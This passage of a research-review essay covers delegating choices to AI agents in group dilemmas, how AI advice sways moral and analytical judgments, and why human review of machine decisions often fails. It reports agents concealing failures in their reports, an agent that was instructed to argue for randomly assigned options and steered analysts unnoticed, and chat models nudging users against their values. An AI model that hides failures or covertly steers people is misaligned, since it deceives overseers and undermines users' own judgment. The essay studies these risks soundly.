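A driver who leaves the air conditioning off gives up a little comfort, but people in a group project also worry that others will take advantage of them. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, studied this with groups of six. Each member started with 40 units of money and could pay 0, 2 or 4 into a fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120, everyone kept their remaining money. Otherwise, there was a 90 per cent chance that they all lost it. A member who paid 2 each round would spend 20 and have 20 left.

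When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. In a second condition, each person chose one of five programs to play for them. One always paid 0, one 2 and one 4. A fourth paid only if the other members had together paid 10 or less in the previous round, and a fifth only if they had paid 10 or more. The programs were named with neutral letters to avoid suggesting which was the decent choice. With these programs, 13 of 15 groups succeeded. In a third condition, people set their own program's starting payment and its responses to the others, and 7 of 8 groups succeeded.

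The rise from 67 to about 87 per cent is based on few groups. It would almost have disappeared if two more of the 12 human groups had reached the target.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues think the programs worked as commitment devices, which hold people to a plan they might otherwise abandon. When people made their own payments, failed groups differed from successful ones mainly between the fourth and sixth rounds, when more members of the failed groups paid nothing. Someone who sees others holding back may stop paying out of anger or fear of exploitation, whereas a program reacts only in ways its owner chose before the game.

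When three people played with three programs taken from earlier successful groups, 11 of 16 groups succeeded, about the same rate as for people alone. In the groups that failed, 80 per cent of the human players believed the humans had paid more, although the programs had paid very slightly more.

Delegation also made earnings less equal. Suppose three members choose programs that always pay 4 and the other three choose programs that never pay. The fund reaches 120 and the group succeeds, but the first three keep nothing while the others keep 40 each. Most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. Fernández Domingos and colleagues attribute this to a wish for control, while *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that the unequal earnings may explain it. People who had configured their own program were more willing to delegate again.

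### When the plan is slightly wrong

A later experiment was less favourable to delegation. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 460 people in 115 groups of four. The target was 80, and groups that missed it had a 50 per cent risk of losing everything, instead of 90 per cent. Each group played once and then played a surprise second game, before which the delegating groups could reprogram their agents.

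The lower risk makes this a harder test of cooperation. When the risk is 90 per cent and nobody pays, each player has a 10 per cent chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. If everyone pays a fair share, each keeps 20 for certain, so cooperating is in everyone's interest. At 50 per cent, paying nothing is also worth 20 on average, so a group could reasonably decide to take the risk.

When the possible payments were 0, 2 or 4, groups with programs paid more into the fund in both games than groups without them. The chance to reprogram didn't remove the difference. If a group without programs lost the first game because some members paid nothing, it tended to give up in the second.

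But the delegating groups did not succeed more often. Their funds averaged 91.78 in the first game, which wasted money, and 79.85 in the second. Because the second average was so close to the target and funds varied widely between groups, many groups fell short. A person playing directly can pay a little extra in the last round if the fund is going to miss by 2, but these participants couldn't change their programs during a game.

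When players could also pay 1 or 3, delegating to programs significantly reduced the share of groups that succeeded. Without programs, 91 per cent succeeded in each game. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people playing for themselves could be a little selfish by paying 1, and that this annoyed the others less than paying nothing.

A mathematical model of the same kind of game had given more reason for optimism. In *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective risk dilemma*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that it is better to have a machine carry out a somewhat flawed plan perfectly than to make mistakes round by round. The people in the five-option groups did better than the model would suggest, probably because they could notice an error and make up for it. Lenaerts, who led the 2025 experiment, concludes in VUB's *How artificial delegates can help us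 act more socially* that delegation works only if people keep thinking about how they configure their programs.

### Less cooperation in the 2026 experiments

In June 2026 Inês Terrucha presented the first results of a much larger programme, which she runs with Nils Köbis at the Research Center Trustworthy Data Science and Security (RC Trust) in Germany. It is designed for 3,200 participants and covers the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt (RC Trust, 2026). People either decide for themselves, must delegate to a machine, or choose whether to delegate. Some write rules for the machine, while others set it a goal, select its training data or write a prompt for a language model.

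When people delegated, they gave more in the dictator game but cooperated less in the other three games. In all four, they were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing for themselves.

The result for the prisoner's dilemma contradicts the experiments with cars. One possible explanation is distrust. A dictator's payoff doesn't depend on anyone else's choice, but in the other games a player who cooperates can lose out if the other doesn't. If people expect less cooperation when machines are involved, as many players in the failed mixed groups apparently did, they have a reason to cooperate less themselves. In the stag hunt, this expectation is enough to make a well-meaning player hunt the hare.

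The kind of instruction may also matter. In the car experiments, people decided what the car would do, while the 2026 programme also includes instruction through goals and training data, which made people less honest in the die-roll task. RC Trust's announcement doesn't separate the results by type of machine or give effect sizes. Until we know whether people who wrote explicit rules also cooperated less, the new findings are a good reason to doubt that delegation generally improves behaviour, but a weaker reason to give up on advance rules.

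Even the dictator result needs some care, because Tontrup and Sprigman found the opposite among people who chose to involve ChatGPT.

### How good machines can lose their users

If people delegate only while it benefits them, they could stop using a machine that always cooperates. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model of a large population in which randomly paired members play the prisoner's dilemma once.

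Their example uses the payoffs in the table above. Suppose there are two types of hospital manager. Selfish managers care only about points. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 points when both sides accept patients, so mutual acceptance is worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they would get by refusing. Nobody can see which type another manager is.

A conditional cooperator who thinks the other side will accept with probability q expects 6q points from accepting and 5q + (1 − q) from refusing, so accepting is better only if q is above one half. If only a third of managers are conditional cooperators, none of them can be confident enough to accept. Everyone refuses and gets 1 point, even though many would have liked to cooperate.

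Now each manager can choose, at no cost, between two kinds of software. One cannot refuse, which is all Ao and Wu mean by calling it "moral AI". The other lets the manager accept or refuse. Both sides see each other's software before they act, so a conditional cooperator who meets a user of moral AI accepts, knowing it is safe.

The first manager to adopt moral AI gets 6 instead of 1 when she meets a conditional cooperator, because both accept, and 0 instead of 1 when she meets a selfish manager. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, she gains from adopting when 5x > 1 − x, or when x is above one sixth. Moral AI can therefore start cooperation with far fewer conditional cooperators than the half otherwise needed.

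When a third of managers are conditional cooperators, 60 per cent of that third adopt the software. The rest hold back because they can already cooperate safely with the adopters, without exposing themselves to selfish managers. In points, leaving out the satisfaction, the averages work out as follows:

- adopters get 1.0, because they earn 3 from the third of managers who are conditional cooperators and nothing from the others
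- conditional cooperators who keep their freedom to refuse get 1.4
- selfish managers get 1.8, because they earn 5 from the fifth of all managers who adopted and 1 from everyone else

The adopters make all the cooperation possible and earn no more points than before, while selfish managers gain the most.

The last assumption is that whichever type earns more points becomes more common over time. As conditional cooperators become rarer, the software becomes less valuable to those who remain. When they make up a quarter of the population, 40 per cent of them use it. At a fifth, 20 per cent do, and at a sixth nobody does. Everyone then refuses patients again, and there are half as many conditional cooperators as at the start. Without the software, their share would have stayed at a third, because everyone was earning the same.

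Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition may favour AI without moral constraints, because it can behave well when that is useful and also take profits that such constraints would rule out. Ao and Wu are similarly pessimistic, but for a different reason. In their model, the constraint makes the software attractive but fails because its success rewards the people who exploit it.

Small changes to the assumptions don't remove the problem. If people see the other side's software only 80 per cent of the time, adoption stops when conditional cooperators make up about 21 per cent of the population instead of 17 per cent. Hiding the software protects some conditional cooperators, but only by making the software less useful. If the constraint fails 10 per cent of the time and the manager can then do as she likes, the software stays attractive until their share falls to about 15.5 per cent, so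 a slightly unreliable constraint does more damage in the long run than a reliable one.

Letting people walk away makes a bigger difference. If managers can decline to deal with anyone whose software leaves them free to refuse, it can be stable for everyone to adopt moral AI. Even selfish managers adopt it, because nobody will deal with them otherwise. Both types of manager then earn 3 points, so neither gains on the other. But Ao and Wu show that outcomes favouring selfish people remain possible, so a right to walk away helps only if enough people use it in this way.

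The model's most doubtful assumption is that the types who earn the most spread. Personal values probably don't spread this way, or do so very slowly. The assumption is more plausible for organisations, where owners replace managers who lose money and competitors copy whatever is profitable. The model also assumes that people meet only once, whereas two hospitals that deal with each other every week would remember who refused last time. It is most useful as a warning about markets full of strangers, where one side has software that can't refuse.

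### Temptation, binding rules and exploitation

Deciding in advance should help most when the temptation comes later. Discomfort, anger, tiredness and fear of looking foolish are weaker a month ahead. But in the die-roll task, people could see the whole gain while writing the rule, so deciding early did not reduce the temptation. This may be why advance rules produced more dishonesty in that task but more cooperation in the car experiments. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite negotiation and trading studies in which people designed more selfish agents. This also fits, since people are encouraged to calculate their gains beforehand when trading.

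Whether a rule should be binding depends on its purpose. If it is meant to make someone think, it can stay open to change, as the car experiments suggest. In a group, though, people may need a binding rule to be sure that the others won't pull out halfway. The experiments with funds show the drawback of such a rule when the plan contains a mistake.

The results of a binding rule also depend on the people the machine deals with. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two could agree on a split. The screen described some players as human and others as AI, although all were human. In groups with both labels, the supposed AI players earned about 18 per cent less. Most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined, and the rest from being left out more often.

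Telling players that the AI represented a human didn't clearly reduce this penalty. So a person who delegates may get a worse deal even if the machine bargains exactly as they would have. The two hospitals should compare what each gives and receives, because a count of completed agreements wouldn't show unequal terms.

### When to ask for rules and when to allow changes

A designer should ask for rules in advance when the same situation comes up repeatedly and the pressure to behave badly arises at the time of the decision. Hospital transfers are a good case, but bonus payments are a poor one because a manager who would profit from a dishonest rule already knows this when she writes the rule. It would be better for someone with no stake in the bonus to write it.

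The rule should protect its user from exploitation, which "always accept" would not do. A better rule accepts patients while three beds are free, but calls the manager if the other hospital has refused twice despite having room. Both hospitals should be able to see the rule, and either should be able to leave the agreement. Ao and Wu mention 2004 work by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showing that programs able to read each other's code can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Such programs can cooperate only with those that will cooperate in return, which is safer than cooperating with everyone.

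People should be able to revise their rules at set times, such as once a month, with a few days before a change takes effect. They could then learn from mistakes but not rewrite a rule in anger. Changes that help the other side could take effect at once. In the collective-risk game, players would be able to raise their payments during a game but not cut them, so a group 2 units short could still reach its target. Nobody seems to have tested this, and some players might plan to pay little and wait for others to make up the difference.

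New facts, however, can justify an exception to what was agreed. If a ward has to close because of an infection, the manager must be able to suspend transfers immediately, whatever she agreed to a month ago. The software should prompt her for the reason and send it to the other hospital, which can check whether the ward closed.

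## Giving people machine advice on moral questions

When cases vary too much to set rules in advance, a machine can recommend an option and leave the choice to a person.

Suppose an 84-year-old woman is ready to leave hospital after a fall. She wants to go back to the flat she shares with her son, but he says he can no longer look after her at night. A discharge nurse who has to arrange either home care or a place in a nursing home asks a language model for advice. It recommends the nursing home and gives two reasons. The nurse finds them convincing and books the place.

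The hospital's records will show this as the nurse's decision. But if she would have booked home care just as confidently had the model recommended it with two equally good reasons, the model's recommendation in effect determined the choice and she approved it. Nobody can check this for a single decision, because she gets only one recommendation, but researchers can check it for groups of people by varying the advice at random.

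### Early experiments

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Krügel and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT, then new, gave inconsistent answers about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The researchers showed people ChatGPT's advice and asked them for their own judgment. People tended to follow the advice and to underestimate its influence on them.

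Around the same time, Leib and colleagues used the die-roll task to test how advice affects behaviour. People who read advice that encouraged dishonesty cheated more, but advice that encouraged honesty did not make people more honest. Neither result depended on whether a language model or a person had written the advice, or on whether participants knew which.

Both experiments used language models much weaker than those of late 2026. A newer model might answer the question about sacrificing one person more consistently, but that would not make people more aware of its influence. Later experiments have looked more closely at what persuades people and whether experts are harder to persuade.

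### An AI against a human majority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people often repeat an obviously wrong answer after hearing a group give it. Venerina and colleagues, who work at the Russian bank Sberbank, adapted his method to compare the influence of an AI with that of a human majority. Their 165 participants judged 18 "trolley" dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several.

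A control group answered without any outside influence. A second group joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answer, four of them before the participant. A third group heard a synthetic voice announce an AI's choice. A fourth group also heard the voice give one or two sentences of justification, for instance that one option preserves more lives. A member of the research team played recordings in place of a real AI. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answer went against accepted moral norms.

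The researchers scored how far people's answers were from a set of predicted answers, with lower scores meaning more conformity. The average was 1.12 with a human majority of six people, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. A sentence or two of justification made a large difference, and the AI that gave reasons had about as much influence as the six people.

"About as much" is a loose description. With roughly 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of around 0.3 between the human majority and the AI with reasons, and that difference would be as large as the effect of adding reasons. The score also isn't a percentage, so it doesn't show how many judgments changed.

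Participants also wrote down their answers after saying them aloud. The spoken and written answers differed in 56 per cent of cases in the group with the human majority, compared with 2.6 per cent for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 per cent for the AI that gave none. Many people apparently went along with the human majority in public but kept their own opinion.

Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons genuinely changed people's minds, and that the change may last. The first claim is plausible, partly because people had less reason to hide their opinions from a machine than from a crowd. One participant in the group that was given no reasons asked what an AI was going to do to him, whereas a crowd might judge him. The experiment did not follow up with participants, so it can't show how long the change lasts.

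In interviews, people who had heard no reasons called the AI a "soulless machine" or assumed that its training was incomplete. Those who had heard reasons often thought it knew more about ethics than they did. One of them said the AI had made the question clearer and given him something of a hint, but that the decision was entirely his own. The discharge nurse would probably describe her decision the same way.

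### Experts who followed a coin toss

In October 2026, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic published a trial close to the nurse's imaginary test. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference (working out from data what causes what). Fifty used Anthropic's agent Claude Code, and 11 chose to work without an agent.

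The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand an advisory programme for its members. Their analysis involved four choices about method, such as whether to calculate the results for every farm or only for those that had enrolled. Each choice had two reasonable options, and the agent argued for one of them, selected at random. It was not allowed to misrepresent the data and had to concede if the evidence went against its option. The analysts didn't know that the agent had a preference.

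Participants chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. On a simple reading, the agent settled some of the choices and the rest matched its preference half of the time by chance. It would then have settled 72 per cent of them, since 72 plus half of the remaining 28 is 86. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives figures between 81 and 92 per cent for the four choices, so the effect appeared in all of them.

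When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned that the arguments came from the AI. In the final questionnaire, 52 per cent said the recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as those who admitted that it had led them.

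The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this effect was not statistically significant in the main analysis, which controlled for participants' characteristics. The researchers attribute the weaker influence to the analysts having numerical results by this stage and a threshold to compare them with. However, the agent's earlier advice could have affected those results.

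### What carries over to moral decisions

The analysts made contested analytical choices, and nobody's rights or welfare depended on the answer. The researchers also deliberately made the agent's preferences stronger than usual. So the 86 per cent is not an estimate of how often a nurse would follow a model's moral advice.

Still, in both situations two options are defensible, neither can be checked against a known correct answer, and the person often forms an opinion while working on the case. The discharge nurse has never met this family, so she has no settled view about where the woman should live. An agent that argues well for one side can persuade her before she has considered the other. She would probably be harder to persuade on a question like assisted dying, about which she may have held firm convictions for years.

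Steering the nurse towards one of two options can do harm even when, as in Kozlovski's cases, the moral reasons don't settle the choice, because the model's arbitrary preference replaces a commitment she could have made herself. If many nurses use the same model, its preference could also lead to thousands of people being moved out of their homes, while each decision looks like an independent judgment.

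### Adviser or decider

People seem more willing to ask a machine for advice than to let it act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people in the US and UK advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. They built the advisers using each participant's answers to a questionnaire about their values. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, for reasons the participant shared. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third used the participant's own values to argue for the opposite option.

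Participants chose to ask the third adviser 40 per cent of the time, about 8 percentage points more often than the adviser that matched them in everything. This is hopeful because it suggests many people want an adviser that challenges them on grounds they accept. But the questionnaire determined which option counted as the participant's own, so some participants may actually have favoured the "opposite" one.

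The preference weakened when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks. The share who wanted none of the advisers rose from 12 per cent for consulting one to 38 per cent for having one act on their behalf. Park and colleagues asked only about hypothetical tasks, so the results reflect attitudes rather than behaviour.

In a 2022 experiment on ethical decisions, either a human or an AI expert advised the participant or made the decision. Participants considered the human more morally trustworthy and the AI more capable. Yet they accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often than the human's.

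These participants doubted the machine's morals but relied on its advice anyway. That should worry designers who limit a machine to advising as a precaution, because they may expect people with such doubts to examine the advice closely. This arrangement leaves the person free to refuse the advice, which is valuable, but it doesn't ensure that she thinks the question through.

### The case for asking a machine

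Two patients in the same situation should get the same decision whichever nurse is on duty. But people are often inconsistent, and a nurse at the end of a night shift may choose the option that requires the fewest phone calls. A model that applies the hospital's own principles could show her that she sent a very similar patient home last week.

A model can also bring up people the nurse has overlooked. She has talked to the mother and the son, but may not have thought about the home carer who would have to lift the woman alone, or the patient in the emergency department waiting for the woman's bed. A single sentence mentioning them could change the decision for good reasons.

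In some settings, good advice from a machine improves decisions and bad advice worsens them about as much. In an experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points, while a chatbot that promoted the worse one lowered it by almost 30. Bad advice is more dangerous on moral questions, because a nurse, unlike an investor, can't look up a year later which option performed better.

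In the trial with analysts, three of the 50 who used the agent made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who worked without it. The median time to finish was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. Those who worked without the agent had chosen to do so and had less experience on average, so the agent may not have caused these differences.

Machine advice can influence people without harming them. A nurse who changes her mind because a colleague made a good point is using her judgment, and the same is true if the point came from a machine. But it is hard to tell whether someone was persuaded by a good point or was worn down or charmed. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose a standard based on deliberative polling, in which ordinary people study balanced information, discuss it and then give their opinions again. If a model moves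 people in the same direction as such a discussion would, its influence is easier to defend. A hospital could try this on a small scale by having nurses, patients and relatives discuss a few past discharges, then checking whether the model moves staff towards the group's conclusions.

People can also rely too little on a machine's advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people checking facts gave AI predictions less weight than they deserved, mostly because they were overconfident about their own information. They also made less effort when the AI sounded confident. A nurse could likewise dismiss good advice because she thinks she understands a family, or accept bad advice when she has hardly met them.

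### The case against

Moral questions often call for doubt, which advice can remove. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When the researchers showed them deliberately wrong AI suggestions, people admitted ignorance far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly.

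These questions had correct answers. But a nurse who is unsure where the woman should live has good reason to ask the family another question or call a colleague, and a confident recommendation may stop her from doing so.

There is also some evidence from everyday use. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports that researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found signs of "action distortion", in which the model steers people towards acting against their own values, in about one in 6,000. That is rare, but so many people use such models that the total is large. The count also relies on signs visible in the conversation, so it might miss an analyst who adopted an agent's argument and later presented it as his own.

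The evidence is stronger for using machines to broaden what people consider than for using them to recommend an answer. The two best-supported benefits, consistency and attention to overlooked interests, don't require the machine to recommend an option.

### Asking for the person's view first

A popular remedy is to have people commit to an opinion before they see the advice. This should make them think about the case and give them something to compare the advice with. Psychologists call this kind of measure cognitive forcing. The remedy has done badly in the most relevant recent tests.

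Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They describe the participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's answer first. The others answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96 per cent accurate, but reduced its actual accuracy from 90 per cent in the first ten cases to 60, 50 and finally zero.

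The AI's answers were wrong in the last ten cases. Participants who saw the advice first rejected it 65 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who had already given their own answer. Before the researchers asked directly about changes, only one in eight participants reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable.

The participants' unaided answers did not get worse during the experiment, but their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who disagreed with a supposedly excellent machine began to doubt themselves. If so, asking people for their own view first could backfire, because it gives them a series of disagreements to worry about. However, the groups were small, and in the last ten cases the researchers deliberately mismatched the sound and the picture on the screen, which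 may itself have confused people.

Unlike questions about heart sounds, moral questions often have no correct answer, so a nurse may trust her own view more than these participants did. The trial with analysts is closer to moral questions in this respect. Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued for anything switched in 60 per cent of cases when it disagreed with them, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed. Nobody had assigned them to state a view, so this doesn't measure the effect of asking for one, but it does show that having a stated view is weak protection against being swayed by the agent.

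It is still worth asking nurses to record a first opinion, because the hospital can then see how often the advice changes it and in which direction. Without that record, the hospital would have to rely on the nurses' own impressions, which are likely to be wrong.

### Other ways to present advice

Warning people about the adviser is easy but seems to do little. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments with more than 2,500 people, some of whom wrote essays on subjects such as the death penalty with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their opinions moved towards the bias, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented this. Greubel and colleagues found that the chatbot was just as persuasive when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

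Having agents present arguments for both options looks more promising. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recommend this, although their trial didn't test it. It fits the results of Venerina and colleagues, because if an AI persuades people by giving reasons, they should hear reasons for each option. But giving both options equal space can make them look equally justified when they aren't. If the woman understands the risks and refuses the nursing home, the hospital usually has no right to send her there, and a neat paragraph in favour of doing so would mislead the nurse.

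The machine could also offer considerations without a verdict. A parallel finding from radiology is encouraging. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information about the case did. A list of considerations can still steer people by what it includes and what it puts first, but the nurse at least has to weigh them herself.

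Delaying the advice might make the nurse harder to sway than someone who clicked "abnormal" a few seconds before seeing it. She could visit the family, discuss the case with a colleague and open the advice an hour later, when she has her own reasons and has explained them to other people. None of these experiments tested such a delay, and it is no use when the decision is urgent.

A written standard may help more than any of these. The agent influenced the analysts least on their final recommendation, where they had a threshold to apply. A hospital can't reduce the woman's case to a number, but it can decide beforehand that a patient who understands the risks goes home unless another person would be in danger. The nurse could then judge the model's advice against that rule rather than by how well it is worded.

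For the discharge decision, a reasonable design would have the nurse talk to the mother and son, then write down which way she leans and why. The model would then list any interests her note leaves out and give the best argument for each option the hospital's standard allows, without recommending one. The software could also randomize the order of the arguments. If nurses tended to favour whichever option came first, the hospital would know that the order was affecting some of their decisions.

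## Making human review of machine decisions work

Suppose the family and the nurse choose the nursing home. The woman's insurer uses a program to estimate how long such patients need to stay, and after 17 days the program decides that the insurer should stop paying. Before the insurer notifies her, one of its reviewers checks the decision and can reverse it. This is human oversight, in which a person checks a machine's decisions and can correct or stop them. Many laws rely on human oversight, but whether it protects the woman depends on the conditions in which the reviewer works.

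### What a reviewer needs

To stop a wrongful refusal, the reviewer needs information about the patient, time to read it, the competence to judge it, the authority to overrule the program and a motive to use that authority. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar list by Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, knowledge, self-control (which an exhausted reviewer may lack) and the intention to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues hold that oversight works only if all four are present, so even a very knowledgeable reviewer is ineffective without the power to intervene.

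Reviewers lack information when they see only what the program used. The file may include the woman's age and diagnosis but not the fact that nobody can help her at night. Reviewers of AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, often have too much information instead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a fast stream of plans, reasoning and actions that nobody can follow in full, and notes that agents sometimes conceal their failures in their reports.

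The time needed for human review is easy to underestimate. Faas and colleagues gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

A reviewer's competence can fade, or never develop if they started the job after the program arrived. Their authority may exist only on paper, for example if a reversal needs the signature of a manager who is never available. A reviewer with a daily quota lacks a motive to disagree with the machine when approving takes one click and reversing takes 40 minutes of paperwork. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that accepting the machine's answer becomes a rational choice in such workplaces.

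The usual result is over-reliance, which means following a machine when it is wrong. Spatola reports that people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and later missed even obvious errors. According to research he cites, explanations help prevent this mainly when reading them is easier than doing the task and people have an incentive to look closely.

### How many errors review prevents and creates

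Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of overruling a machine that was right. Suppose the program makes 1,000 decisions and 20 of them are wrongful. A reviewer catches 60 per cent of the wrongful decisions and wrongly overturns 3 per cent of the 980 sound ones. She catches 12 wrongful decisions and misses 8, but creates about 29 new errors, so her review raises the number of wrong decisions from 20 to about 37.

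Even an error rate of 3 per cent matters when sound decisions outnumber wrongful ones by 49 to 1. At these rates, review reduces the total number of errors only if more than about 48 of the 1,000 decisions are wrongful.

The workload matters too. At ten minutes per case, reviewing 1,000 decisions takes 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. If the insurer allows 33 hours, the reviewer has two minutes per case. The table uses invented but plausible rates to show what might happen.

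| Reviewer | Wrongs caught | Sound decisions overturned | Wrongs stopped | Wrongs missed | New errors | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Ten minutes per case | 60% | 3% | 12 | 8 | 29 | 37 |
| Two minutes, still overrules often | 30% | 3% | 6 | 14 | 29 | 43 |
| Two minutes, approves nearly everything | 10% | 0.5% | 2 | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| Ten minutes, with better information | 90% | 1% | 18 | 2 | 10 | 12 |

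Counting errors is a misleading way to compare reviewers if the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. By that count, the reviewer who approves nearly everything does better than the one who takes ten minutes and catches six times as many wrong decisions. But a wrongful refusal may send a frail woman home alone, whereas a wrong reversal makes the insurer pay for a few unnecessary days. The ten-minute reviewer prevents 12 wrongful refusals but causes 29 wrong reversals, so her work is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is at least two and a half times as bad. In child protection, both errors can be grave, because a needless investigation frightens a family and a missed one may leave a child in danger.

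Reviewing fewer cases can help. Suppose the insurer can pick out 200 decisions that include 15 of the 20 wrongful refusals. The reviewer can then spend ten minutes on each within the same 33 hours. At her original rates, she catches 9 of the 15 and introduces about 6 new errors. That leaves about 17 wrong decisions, including the five wrongful refusals she never sees.

The insurer could instead have a second person check the 41 decisions she reversed. If the second person undoes 80 per cent of the mistaken reversals and 10 per cent of the correct ones, about 15 wrong decisions remain. However, checking only reversals makes overruling more work than approving, so it may discourage her from overruling.

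### Reviewing a program that discriminates

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a biased program. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and decide how much borrowed money to repay. They then trained programs to predict who would do well. The "generic" programs used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" programs left out gender and nationality.

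1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, either unaided or with recommendations from a fair or a generic program. The researchers warned those with the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals without a program favoured women. The fair program removed this preference, and the generic one turned it into discrimination against women. The generic program also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

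The professionals often overruled the programs. Even when a program graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Some of these reversals reflected their own preferences, since Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italians. A high rate of reversals is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer is protecting anyone. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to overrule.

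Reviewers in the experiment saw only the characteristics that the program also used, and their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed. A reviewer who can't call a referee or meet the applicant has little basis for correcting a recommendation except her own opinions.

### Child protection

Workers at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have more information than their screening tool. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 the tool has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If it predicts a high enough risk that the authorities will remove a child from home, workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

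For a while, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to see whether workers noticed the errors. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. Their suspicions were often right, as more than half of the investigated reports with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated reports in that range.

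Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. Some of the wrongly marked families may have needed a visit for other reasons, but the workers probably corrected only part of the error. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, so the fault was a fairly mild test of human review.

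De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did so well. They had the details of the call, they could look up the correct records themselves, they had time to do so, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study can't separate these reasons.

Cheng and colleagues examined racial disparities in the same county in 2022, then repeated the analysis with corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). They calculate that following the tool alone would have meant investigating 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers who used the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 per cent, a gap of 7.1 points.

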